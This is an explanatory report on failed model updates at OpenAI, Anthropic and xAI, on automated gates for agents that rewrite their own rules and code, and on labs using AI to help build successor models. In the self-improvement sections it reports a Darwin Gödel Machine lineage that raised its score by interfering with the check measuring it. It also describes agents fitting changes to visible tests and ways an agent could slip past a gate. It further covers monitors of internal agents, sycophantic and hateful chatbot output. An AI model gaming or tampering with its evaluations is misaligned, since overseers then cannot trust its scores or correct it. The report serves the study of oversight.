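By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's written instructions that night, which quickly reduced the harm, and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. The full rollback took about 24 hours.

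OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B test looks good. It also planned to add sycophancy to its release evaluations, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates. Letting impressions block a release will probably delay some good updates. It's unclear how many, because OpenAI hasn't reported how often its testers feel uneasy about a model that turns out to be fine.

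### Anthropic's model gets worse without changing

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude began to complain about its answers. McAllister (2025), in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, traces the decline to faults in the systems that run the model:

- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could handle much longer inputs.
- From 25 August, a wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips occasionally gave a high probability to words that should almost never appear. Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers, and some code contained obvious errors.
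- At about the same time, new code for choosing each next word triggered a latent defect in the compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for the TPU chips. The most probable word sometimes dropped out of consideration.

Like Power Peg, the compiler fault was an old problem that a later change exposed. In December 2024 Anthropic added a workaround for a bug that occasionally dropped the most probable next word. Engineers removed the workaround the following August because they believed they had fixed the cause, but it had also been hiding a deeper fault. That fault came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and on whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

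Anthropic's evaluations were not sensitive enough to detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still completes the task. The routing fault initially affected only about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, so even if all of them had failed, the average success rate would have fallen by at most about 0.8 percentage points.

That average also doesn't show how unevenly the fault affected users. After one request went to the wrong server, follow-up messages usually went there too, so a few people could have a whole conversation affected while most noticed nothing. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and the share of requests misrouted peaked at 16% two days later. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message.

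Complaints increased on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change. The three faults produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the reports seemed contradictory. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. There was some reason to doubt the complaints too, because claims that a model has got worse often turn out to be unfounded, as Willison (2025) noted at the time.

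Google advises running one canary at a time, partly because overlapping changes are hard to tell apart. Detailed user reports still helped Anthropic isolate the bugs, and the company thanks users for them in its incident record, *Model output quality* (2025).

Anthropic fixed the routing fault on 4 September, a month after it began, and finished rolling out the fix on 18 September. The company developed more sensitive evaluations and promised to run them continuously on the systems that serve customers, because a test on a separate copy can't detect a request that goes to the wrong server. It also added an automatic check for unexpected characters.

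### Claude Code loses its train of thought

Seven months later, a similar pattern of complaints led Anthropic to faults that better tests of the model and its servers would not have caught. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that symptoms varied widely depending on when people used the programming agent and which features they relied on. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, identifies three changes to the harness as the cause. These changes did not affect the model's weights or the API that other companies use to build products on Claude.

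| Change | Intended benefit | Live in 2026 | Result of internal tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | Shorter waits | 4 March to 7 April (34 days) | Slightly worse answers, much faster |
| Deleting old reasoning when a user returns to an idle session | Cheaper, faster restarts | 26 March to 10 April (15 days) | No fault found |
| A limit on the length of answers | Less wordy output | 16 to 20 April (4 days) | No regression found |

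Anthropic deliberately lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort because, at the higher setting, Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. The change cut waiting times and let people do more within their usage limits, so it would have looked like a success to anyone measuring speed and usage. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the new default. Usage data could make this look like satisfaction, but many people never change a default. Anthropic reversed the change after users said they would rather have the more intelligent setting by default and choose less effort for simple tasks.

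The forgetfulness came from a programming error. Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation so that it can see why it made each edit. Anthropic meant to delete older reasoning once, when someone returned after more than an hour, but the program kept deleting reasoning on every later turn. Claude carried on with less and less record of what it was trying to do.

This change passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's staff. A test that lasts less than an hour can't trigger the fault unless it simulates the wait. Two unrelated experiments also made the fault hard to reproduce. One of them suppressed it in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Engineers took over a week to find and confirm the cause. Anthropic described idle sessions as a corner case, but Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude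 Code quality reports*, says he prompts more in old sessions than in new ones.

Comparing the cost of resumed sessions in a canary and a control might have exposed the error without any measure of the model's intelligence. The change was designed to make sessions cheaper, but it made some of them more expensive. Anthropic stores the work of processing a conversation so that the next turn can reuse it, and deleting text each turn prevented this. The company believes this is why some users ran through their allowances faster than expected.

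Anthropic later gave the faulty change to its AI reviewer. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, provided it could also see the related code, while the older Opus 4.6 missed it. The newer model's success is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew which change to check, and the test doesn't show how many false alarms the reviewer would raise on good changes.

Two sentences in Claude's instructions limited it to 25 words between actions and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Anthropic tested the limit for several weeks, found no regression, and released it with Opus 4.7. After the complaints, engineers removed individual lines from the instructions, a method called ablation, and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop from the limit for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so Anthropic removed it.

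A drop that small is hard to detect. Suppose the instruction reduces the success rate from 70% to 67%. If each version were tested on a separate sample of 500 tasks, the difference between the two rates would typically vary by about three percentage points by chance. Having an 80% chance of detecting the real drop would take about 3,800 tasks per version. Running both versions on the same tasks reduces that number, because some of the random variation cancels out. More evaluations also help, but they make it more likely that at least one will show a drop by chance.

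Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model every time it changes Claude Code's instructions, and to keep testing the effect of each line. More of its staff will use exactly the version that customers get. Any change that might make Claude less intelligent will also have a soak period, a wider set of evaluations and a gradual rollout.

A soak period would help with the deletion error only if it included people returning to old sessions. A gradual rollout would have helped with the change to reasoning effort, because Anthropic could have compared complaints from people on the old and new settings instead of trying to tell complaints about the change from the usual ones. For the length limit, the ablation was probably the most valuable step, because Anthropic released the instruction with a new model, which made it hard to tell which of the two had caused a problem.

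OpenAI had a similar problem with its programming agent, Codex, in May 2026. According to AI Scroll's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, OpenAI announced an investigation and said the next day that it had fixed two possible causes. It published no formal postmortem, so outsiders can't tell what tests those faults had passed.

### Grok's old instructions come back

xAI's chatbot Grok replies to posts on the social network X, where anyone can see a bad answer. On 14 May 2025 someone changed its instructions so that it would give a particular response on a political topic, and it kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI called the change unauthorised. The Decoder (2025) reports that the company had given the same explanation for an incident in February.

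xAI did have a review process for such changes. The person who made this one got around it, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The company promised further checks to stop employees from changing the instructions without review, and a team to watch at all hours for bad answers that automated systems miss. It would also publish the instructions, so that, as IT-Online quotes the company, the public could "give feedback to every prompt change".

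In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler. Czopek's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025) reports that xAI had updated Grok's published instructions over the 4 July weekend to tell it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. But xAI blamed a different change, a code update late on 7 July, which it said had brought back a set of old instructions by mistake (Engadget, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, 2025). The old instructions were live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot.

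The company used ablation to find the lines responsible, which Willison (2025) reproduces from Grok's statement. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Others told it to match the tone of the post it was answering, reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. When a thread already contained hate speech, Grok followed these instructions by adding more.

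A reviewer might well have objected to the line about causing offence, but matching someone's tone and being engaging are ordinary aims for a chatbot. Engagement is also a poor measure of whether such instructions work, because an offensive reply can attract many responses. A canary test that counted responses could therefore favour the worse version.

xAI's explanation leaves some doubt about the cause. The old line about offending people closely resembles the one xAI had deliberately added a few days earlier, and the company did not publish enough to separate their effects. If its account is right, the measures it promised in May had a gap. Reviewing and publishing the instructions is little protection if other code can add to them afterwards. A program could close this gap by comparing the complete text that reaches the model with the text that someone approved, and blocking any difference.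 xAI said it removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new instructions.

The Grok fault was live for less than a day, while Anthropic's routing fault lasted a month. Grok's posts were public and shocking, so thousands of people could recognise the problem from a single example, whereas slightly worse code in a private conversation attracts much less attention.

### Faults that no metric covers

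If a change damages something that no metric covers, the canary and the control look the same, however much traffic they handle. For example, an answer that wrongly reassures a customer doesn't count as a server error.

Suppose the airline asks customers to rate each chat, and its agent adds a rule to sound more reassuring. When a customer asks whether 40 minutes is long enough to change planes, the agent now answers that it should be fine. Ratings rise, but some of those customers miss their connections weeks later, after the change has passed its canary. If the agent keeps whichever rules raise its ratings, it will keep making this mistake, and a person who approves changes by looking at the ratings won't prevent it.

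The airline could record which version each customer spoke to and later compare missed connections between the two groups. This would catch the fault, but only after the customers had travelled, and only if someone had thought to count missed connections. The airline could also have people read a sample of conversations from each version. That is slow and depends on judgment, but a reader can object to something nobody had thought to check for, as OpenAI's testers did.

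OpenAI used limited release and close monitoring in this way for a newer model trained to work on its own for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes how OpenAI's staff saw unwanted behaviour that the company's existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations, and improved both the model and its safeguards. It also began monitoring whole sequences of the model's actions before restoring limited access. This is OpenAI's account of its own success, and it doesn't show how many faults went unnoticed. Anthropic's staff also used Claude Code internally, but many had a different version from customers, and they missed the fault that made Claude Code forget.

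## Agents that rewrite their own instructions and code

People wrote the updates that made ChatGPT, Claude Code and Grok worse. In several research systems, though, an AI agent rewrites its own instructions or code, and a program decides which changes to keep. Nobody approves the individual changes, so these experiments show how well automated checks work without human review.

### A gate for self-written rules

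In the system that Tayebati and colleagues built, software outside the agent looks for failures and decides which of the agent's rules persist. After each turn, it scores the agent from 0 to 1 for task progress and coherence. A low score early in a long task means little, so the software follows the trend. It flags a problem if the score goes ten turns without a meaningful gain and its best so far is below 0.5, or if it falls more than 0.15 below its best. If a closer check of the latest step also finds a fault, such as a call to the wrong tool, the software saves the session as a test case. The agent can then read the record and write a rule.

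To test the rule, the software replays up to five saved sessions with the rule in force. At most three contain the kind of failure that the rule is meant to fix, and at most two are protected cases. The rule has to meet two conditions:

- It raises the score it is aimed at by at least 0.05 in at least one of the failed sessions.
- It doesn't lower any score by 0.05 or more in any replayed session.

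No gain can make up for breaking the second condition. Suppose the airline's round-trip rule raises the score on a failed booking from 0.40 to 0.70. The airline's agent keeps the rule if it also lowers the score on a one-way booking from 0.90 to 0.86, but loses the rule if that score falls to 0.84.

When a session is impractical to replay, the software monitors the next three sessions and keeps the rule if the failure stops or becomes rare enough. This test is much weaker because it covers only three sessions, which involve different tasks and include no protected cases. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks where replay was unavailable, the agents proposed 70 rules and the software kept all 70.

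### Rules that fix one thing and break another

Tayebati and colleagues ran four models on four sets of tasks: using apps, typing commands, and handling simulated customer service for an airline and for a shop. Each model attempted each set with and without the rule-writing system, which gave 16 paired runs. The agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the gate kept 1,244.

Replay accounted for 383 of the rejections. In 172 of them, the rule did not fix its target. In the other 211, or 55%, the rule fixed its target but damaged a protected case, in one instance lowering the task-completion score by 0.60. A gate that tested only the original failure would have kept all 211. Another 420 rules fixed their targets and passed replay, so about a third of the rules that worked as intended also did detectable damage elsewhere.

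The true share could be higher or lower. The software checked at most two protected cases for each rule, so it probably missed some damage. It could also have counted random variation as damage, since an agent can handle the same task differently each time. Tayebati and colleagues did not measure how often a rule would get the same verdict if it were checked again.

Adding more protected cases solves only one of these problems. If a rule harms one in ten of the tasks the agent does well, two protected cases chosen at random would expose it 19% of the time (1 − 0.9²), and twenty would expose it 88% of the time. But if a harmless rule has a 5% chance of appearing harmful in each case, it would be wrongly rejected about 10% of the time with two cases and 64% of the time with twenty. Running each case several times would reduce these false alarms but would take more computation. Choosing cases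 related to the rule, which Tayebati and colleagues suggest but did not test, would also help. For the round-trip rule, the airline would learn more from replaying one-way and multi-city bookings than from replaying refunds.

Protected cases also go out of date. If the airline starts charging for a second bag, a saved session in which the bag was free will make the correct new rule look like a regression. Agents already struggle with such changes. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) tested agents on tasks whose rules changed partway through. Two methods for updating an agent's written instructions, SkillOpt and Trace2Skill, led to worse performance after the first change and recovered only after the second. An outdated protected case would slow them further, so someone has to revise the cases when the policy changes. If the agent could do this itself, it could also delete the cases it fails.

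### How much the agents improved

The agents with self-written rules scored higher in all 16 pairs, but only two of the improvements were statistically clear. The average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra rose from 0.701 to 0.723 on the app tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 0.669 to 0.701 in the simulated shop. Sixteen results in the same direction would be unlikely if the system had no effect, although the pairs are not independent, because different models attempted the same tasks. The agents also received notices about their failures and often took extra turns, so the rules may not account for all of the improvement.

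It's also unclear how much the gate contributed, because Tayebati and colleagues never tested an agent that adopts every rule it writes. They call this the main missing experiment. The 211 rejected rules suggest that such an agent would do worse, but some of those rules might have been harmless, and keeping a rule changes which failures the agent meets next and therefore which rules it writes.

The system was expensive for gains of this size, raising the cost of running the tasks from $177 to $304. On the app tasks, an attempt took nearly two minutes instead of about 20 seconds, a delay that customers in a live chat would notice. The agent spent most of the extra time waiting for its scores after each turn.

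### Seventy good rules and a worse agent

In one run, GPT-5.6 Luna fell behind the same model without rules, even though every rule it kept had passed the gate. It started the app tasks with a slight lead of 0.017 but was 0.016 behind by the last quarter of the run. Over the same period, its average number of active rules grew from 13 to 70, and the text it processed per turn rose from 1.5 to 2.5 times that of the agent without rules.

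Tayebati and colleagues suggest that the rules may have competed for the model's attention, or that rules that worked separately may have given conflicting instructions, but they can't tell which from their data. The decline could also be due to chance. They had this kind of data for five runs, and a trend this strong would appear in at least one of five about 10% of the time by chance alone. A growing set of rules doesn't always cause a decline, since in another run on the same tasks, GPT-5.6 Terra went from 10 rules to 47 and stayed ahead throughout.

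To guard against this problem, the system replayed the saved cases with all the active rules in force and looked for any score that had fallen by 0.05 or more. But the average decline was smaller than that, spread over many tasks, and measured on the whole stream of work rather than on saved failures. Replaying an old case may also not recreate the large collection of rules that the agent has to search during live work.

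The researchers saw the decline only because they also ran an agent without any rules. A company relying on the gate alone would have seen it approve 78 rules over the whole run, with no warning of a decline. The company could make the same comparison by sending a small share of live tasks to a copy of the agent with no self-written rules. It could also limit the number of active rules so that the agent had to drop an old rule before adding a new one, which this system did not do.

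### Accepting every revision

*Scale and Selection* (Wei, Tan and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison missing from the rule-writing study, but with a different kind of agent. This agent controls a simulated robot arm by viewing screenshots of a 3D scene and moving a virtual gripper. A second agent, running the same model in a separate session, reads the records of each round and makes one change to the first agent's harness. The model's weights stay the same.

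In one version of the experiment, every revision became the starting point for the next. In the other, the program kept a revised harness (the challenger) only if it completed more of a fixed set of tasks than the current one (the champion). Wei and colleagues tried both rules with test sets of different sizes. They then measured the final champions on 100 attempts at tasks that neither agent had seen. The original harness succeeded 51% of the time on those tasks.

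| Test cases per round | Success on those cases when accepting every revision | Final champion's success on unseen tasks, after 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Fell from 40% to 0% in 20 rounds | 47% |
| 10 | Fell from 30% to 10% in 20 rounds | 54% |
| 20 | Fell from 40% to 15% in 20 rounds | 51% |
| 100 | Fell from 42% to 38% in 10 rounds | 67% |

Accepting every revision made the agent worse at every size. With 100 cases, it improved to 47% by round five and then dropped as low as 34%. Bad revisions stayed in place, and later ones built on them. Most revisions were not improvements. In the run that reached 67%, the program rejected 22 of 30.

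The gate was useful only with enough test cases. With ten, the champion scored 70% on those cases but only 54% on unseen tasks, because a change that helps with two or three particular cases out of ten looks like a large improvement. With five, the final champion did slightly worse on unseen tasks than the harness it started from. An automated gate with too few tests can therefore keep approving changes that don't make the agent any better.

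The rise from 51% to 67% is uncertain. With 100 attempts each, the real improvement could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 29 percentage points, and the researchers ran only one campaign at each size. They also ran a shorter campaign on simulated kitchen tasks, where two accepted revisions raised success from 2% to 37% and the gate rejected the next two. This campaign had no unseen tasks, but the revised harness also raised the success rate of a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, from 37% to 83%.

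A champion-challenger rule compares total scores, so it can accept a revision that a protected-case test would reject. A revision that fixes ten tasks and breaks nine others still scores one point higher than the current version. This may be fine for a robot in a simulation, but the airline would not want an agent that books more round trips but starts losing wheelchair requests. The airline could require a higher total and also reject any revision that breaks a task where failure would be serious.

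In a simulation, discarding a failed challenger leaves little damage behind. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that learn from their own experience, points out that restoring old software does not repair an object the robot has damaged. Likewise, restoring a customer-service agent's old rules does not fix a real booking it mishandled while testing a bad rule, so the airline should replay its cases on a copy of the booking system.

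### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. *Goedel Machines* sets out the theory, but nobody has a practical way to prove such things about a modern AI agent. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with tests. Their system starts with one simple coding agent and builds an archive of its descendants by repeating five steps:

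1. The program picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.
2. A model reads the parent's record of a task it failed and proposes a general improvement.
3. The parent makes the change to a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The child attempts ten programming tasks and, if it does well enough, 50 or so more.
5. The program adds the child to the archive if it still works and can still edit code.

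A child can enter the archive even if it scores lower than its parent. This let the system explore changes that helped only later, and two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents. After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems in open-source software, compared with 20% for the original. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents added features such as more precise file editing and a step that compares several attempted solutions, while the underlying model stayed the same.

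The researchers also tried the system without an archive, so that each working child replaced its parent even if it scored lower. As in the robot experiment, this worked poorly, and the best score in 80 rounds was 23.3%.

Keeping weaker versions works in a laboratory because nobody depends on them. An airline could also keep a large archive of experimental agents, provided that customers dealt only with those that had passed a stricter check. It would need one rule for which agents the search may build on and another for which may serve customers.

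### Seven repairs and six new failures

A later paper, *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026), uses the public records of the Darwin Gödel Machine to cast doubt on how well its agents understood their own failures. If an agent learns from the failure it is shown, its change should fix that failure more often than others. Of the 145 changes that could be checked, 12 fixed the failure that had prompted them, while chance alone would predict about 16.

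A typical change in the main SWE-bench run fixed about seven tasks out of 58 and broke about six. He then simulated a process in which changes are no better than neutral on average and the program selects among them by score. The best simulated agent typically reached 51%, close to the real system's 50%. The simulation shows that selection could have produced the real gains even if the changes were little better than guesses, though it doesn't prove that this is how they came about.

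An agent's explanation of a change is therefore weak evidence that the change will work. A reviewer who read "this lets the agent edit a range of lines instead of a whole file" would probably approve, with no way of knowing which six tasks the change would break. Test results are better evidence, although some of the seven repairs and six failures were probably due to chance, since each agent was tested only once.

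The figures also show that forbidding all regressions is hard. If all 58 tasks had been protected cases, the typical change would have failed, as would many that raised the total score. A gate that checks only two cases lets most such changes through. A company has to decide which tasks to protect and accept some regressions on the rest.

These agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer ones may do better. In separate experiments by He with small models, showing a model the failure it was meant to fix could help. One model fixed that failure 20 percentage points more often than when it saw a different failure of the same kind. Even then, the fix did not reliably improve results on new questions.

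Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that, in a side experiment, one lineage of the system raised its score by interfering with the check that measured it. The researchers noticed the interference in the record of changes.

### Later Gödel machines

Several groups have since changed how the search works. The Huxley-Gödel Machine picks parents by how well their descendants do instead of by their own scores. It reached 56.7% on a 60-task sample of SWE-bench, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026). *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent more evidence before it edits itself. The agent can compare its own attempts at two tasks, or its attempt at one task with that of an agent from another branch of the family.

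In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the part that turns a failure into a proposed change, and the agents could not edit it. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) let the agent rewrite the procedure it uses to improve itself.

| System | Tasks | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | SWE-bench sample | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine, rerun by Liu and colleagues | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 73.3% |
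| Mendel Gödel Machine | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 78.3% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine, rerun by Liu and colleagues | Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8% | 77.9% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8% | 93.2% |
| Hyperagents | Polyglot, all tasks | 8.4% | 26.7% |

The final scores are not directly comparable because the systems used different models and starting agents. Liu and colleagues ran two systems side by side, which is a fairer comparison, but the two differed by only three tasks out of 60 on SWE-bench. The difference on Polyglot was much larger.

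An agent can also improve on the tasks that guide its changes without improving elsewhere. The Huxley agent that rose from 50.8% to 77.9% on Polyglot did slightly worse than the original agent on a sample from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of tasks, scoring 13.3% compared with 16.7%. The Mendel agent scored 26.7% on the same sample. Testing the two agents only on Polyglot would not have revealed this difference.

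Hyperagents also worked outside programming. On predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper, the typical score on unseen papers rose from zero to 71%, partly because the first agent had failed to give its answers in the required format and later agents fixed this. The improvement procedures also carried over to a new subject, which is better evidence of progress. Procedures developed on paper review and robotics produced agents that graded mathematics with a typical score of 63%, whereas the original procedure produced agents that typically scored zero.

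The hyperagents built themselves a memory of past changes. In one run, after a revision, the agent's accuracy on paper review fell from 61% to 52%, and it was accepting 94% of papers. It recorded this as an overcorrection and wrote stricter criteria for its next version. Such notes could also help a person reviewing the agent's changes, alongside independent test results.

Live-SWE-Agent, another such system, is closer to a live product. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it changes its own tools while working on a task.

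### What these gates assume

All of these gates depend on an evaluator that the agent does not change. Hyperagents could rewrite their improvement procedure, but in the main experiments they could not change how the system scored them or chose parents for new versions. Wei and colleagues told the revising agent not to change the evaluation, and their program sent back any revision that did. These restrictions limit what an agent can improve, but they are reasonable because they keep the scores meaningful.

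Even if an agent can't edit the evaluator, it can write a change that suits the tests and little else if it can see them, as happened with the ten robot cases. It can do this without intending to cheat. StrongDM often hides its test scenarios from its coding agents for this reason. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) notes that AIDE², a system that rewrites its own code, keeps a rewrite only after a hidden evaluation. Hidden tests can reveal that an agent has gamed the visible scores that guide its search, but they don't prevent it.

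Tayebati and colleagues also assume that the agent isn't trying to defeat the gate. They don't claim to stop an agent that manipulates the evaluator, stores its behaviour somewhere the gate doesn't check, or writes a rule whose harm no metric measures. An agent could do some of this by accident. Suppose the airline's agent can add comments to bookings and writes "always offer this customer a refund" on one booking. Later sessions read the comment and follow it, so the agent has given itself a lasting instruction that no gate has tested. To prevent this, the airline would have to find every place where the agent can write something it will later read.

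The evaluator can also be wrong even when nothing interferes with it. During development, the AI judges in Tayebati and colleagues' system marked agents down for using the system's own tools for reading notices and rules. About 14% of the judges' explanations that the researchers sampled contained this mistake, and clearer instructions cut it to 0.17%. The researchers had also set the replay test's length limit in the wrong units on the airline tasks, so many replays stopped before they reached the behaviour in question. The gate still issued verdicts, and someone had to examine the replays to discover that some had tested very little.

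## How far AI developers let models build their successors

The agents in those experiments rewrote their own instructions and code but did not change the underlying model. Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI now use their models to help build the next ones, including their weights. Outsiders can't track a change from proposal to release at these companies, so most of the evidence comes from what the companies publish and from the few evaluators they have given access.

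Three decisions matter here: whether to merge code, start a training run, or deploy a model. Merging code adds a change to the company's shared programs, including those that train models. A training run uses that code and a lot of data to produce new weights. Deploying a model puts it to work for customers or inside the company. Internal use deserves as much attention as public release, because a model that customers never see can still help write its successor.

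### AlphaEvolve speeds up Gemini's training

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is the clearest early example of a model speeding up its successor's training. In its search, Gemini models propose changes to a program, software scores each version, and the best versions become the starting points for more changes (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025).

Training Gemini involves multiplying enormous grids of numbers. The program cuts each grid into tiles that suit the chip, and a rule sets the tile size. AlphaEvolve rewrote that rule. The researchers collected grid shapes from real use, had AlphaEvolve tune the rule on half of them, and kept the other half to check that it worked more generally. They timed the versions on real chips. The new rule made the multiplication 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, which implies that the multiplication had taken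 up roughly a twentieth of that time.

This change was easy to verify. Tile size affects how fast the chip finishes the multiplication but not the mathematics, so a bad rule could waste time but could hardly make Gemini less truthful. A program can also measure speed within minutes. Most changes to a training process, such as a new mix of training data, are harder to verify.

People did more of the checking when a change could affect the result. AlphaEvolve also sped up code for attention, the part of a model that relates words to one another. Software compared the new code with the original on random inputs, and experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input. Google's researchers also decided to deploy a rule that AlphaEvolve wrote for assigning jobs to machines in the company's data centres. They tested it on recent workloads it had not been tuned on,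 rolled it out, and found that it recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources.

Google has since built AlphaEvolve into other research tools. Google Research's *A New Era of Discovery* describes one prototype, Computational Discovery, that generates and scores thousands of versions of a program. The approach still needs a score that software can calculate. Savings of 1% also add up slowly, since ten of them would reduce training time by less than 10%.

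### Google still has people steering most changes

By October 2026, AI was writing most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). The other 12% may still have had human approval, because a person can read and accept a finished change without having steered or contributed to it.

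The news aggregator Particle News reports that Google executives described final sign-off on agents' changes as part of an engineer's job. Google had earlier announced that AI drafted about 75% of its new code and that engineers approved it, though Particle News notes that the company didn't say how it measured that share.

In a talk listed as AI Engineer's *Research to Reality with Google DeepMind* (2026), Google DeepMind engineer Benoit Schillings argued that generating code has become comparatively easy, while software architecture, planning and understanding a large codebase remain difficult. This is one reason people are still needed. Faster coding can also speed up research only to a limited extent. In a discussion of Anthropic's output, Kwa considers the case where work other than coding is a strict bottleneck. If that work took half of everyone's time and couldn't be sped up, even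 instant coding would at most double their output.

Google DeepMind reported in October that its AI progress had not sped up significantly. It credited the unusually good results of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November and reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. Both accounts could be true if AI's help is offsetting the growing difficulty of finding improvements. The lab may also have changed its mind, or Kavukcuoglu may have spoken less carefully in an interview than the lab would write in a technical report.

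### Anthropic measures Claude's share of the work

In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing figures on how much of its research and development its own model does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also covers the oversight of AI agents and the use of computing power. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), reports that Claude "led" about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator on more than 90%. None of the measured work was fully autonomous.

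These shares are based largely on Claude's own judgments. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and internal messages and sorted them into categories. Claude then studied how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude judged how automated it was. Both copies could have the same mistaken idea of what counts as leading, so the 26% is best treated as approximate. Such an error would not easily explain a rise as large as the one since February.

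People see little of this activity. One automated monitor checks agents' actions before they happen. In August it blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion decisions, or over 20,000. Another system examines finished work and flags around 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 go to a person. People are relying on the software's ranking, and a harmful change that the software rates as routine won't reach them. The figures also don't include harmful actions that the monitors missed.

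Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, and people review at least some of the company's code. For example, a change that made Claude Code discard its reasoning had passed human review. Anthropic has not publicly documented whether a person must approve every merge.

### METR finds progress at twice the old rate

The best outside evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing.

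METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main estimate, from an index that combines many benchmarks, was a speedup of 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI.

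Anyone who looked only at released products could have missed this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone fit a steady pace with a single jump, but that the unreleased ones rule out that pattern. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so readers have to take much of this on trust. METR also acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

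A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up for the researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the argument. She works at METR but was writing for herself and had not seen the redacted evidence. A simplified version goes like this:

1. Models improve through more computing power and through better methods. Suppose each used to supply half of the progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate. To double the total, methods must improve three times as fast (0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2).
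2. Finding better methods takes labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, labour has to rise by the square of the improvement, so 3² = 9 times.

Cotra estimates about four to nine times, and perhaps ten today, because the easy discoveries are made first. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about twelve times. These are rough numbers based on a very simple model of research. But if the true figure is even half of ten, a manager who used to approve one research change a day would now have five waiting.

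### A threshold that measurement can't settle

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause.

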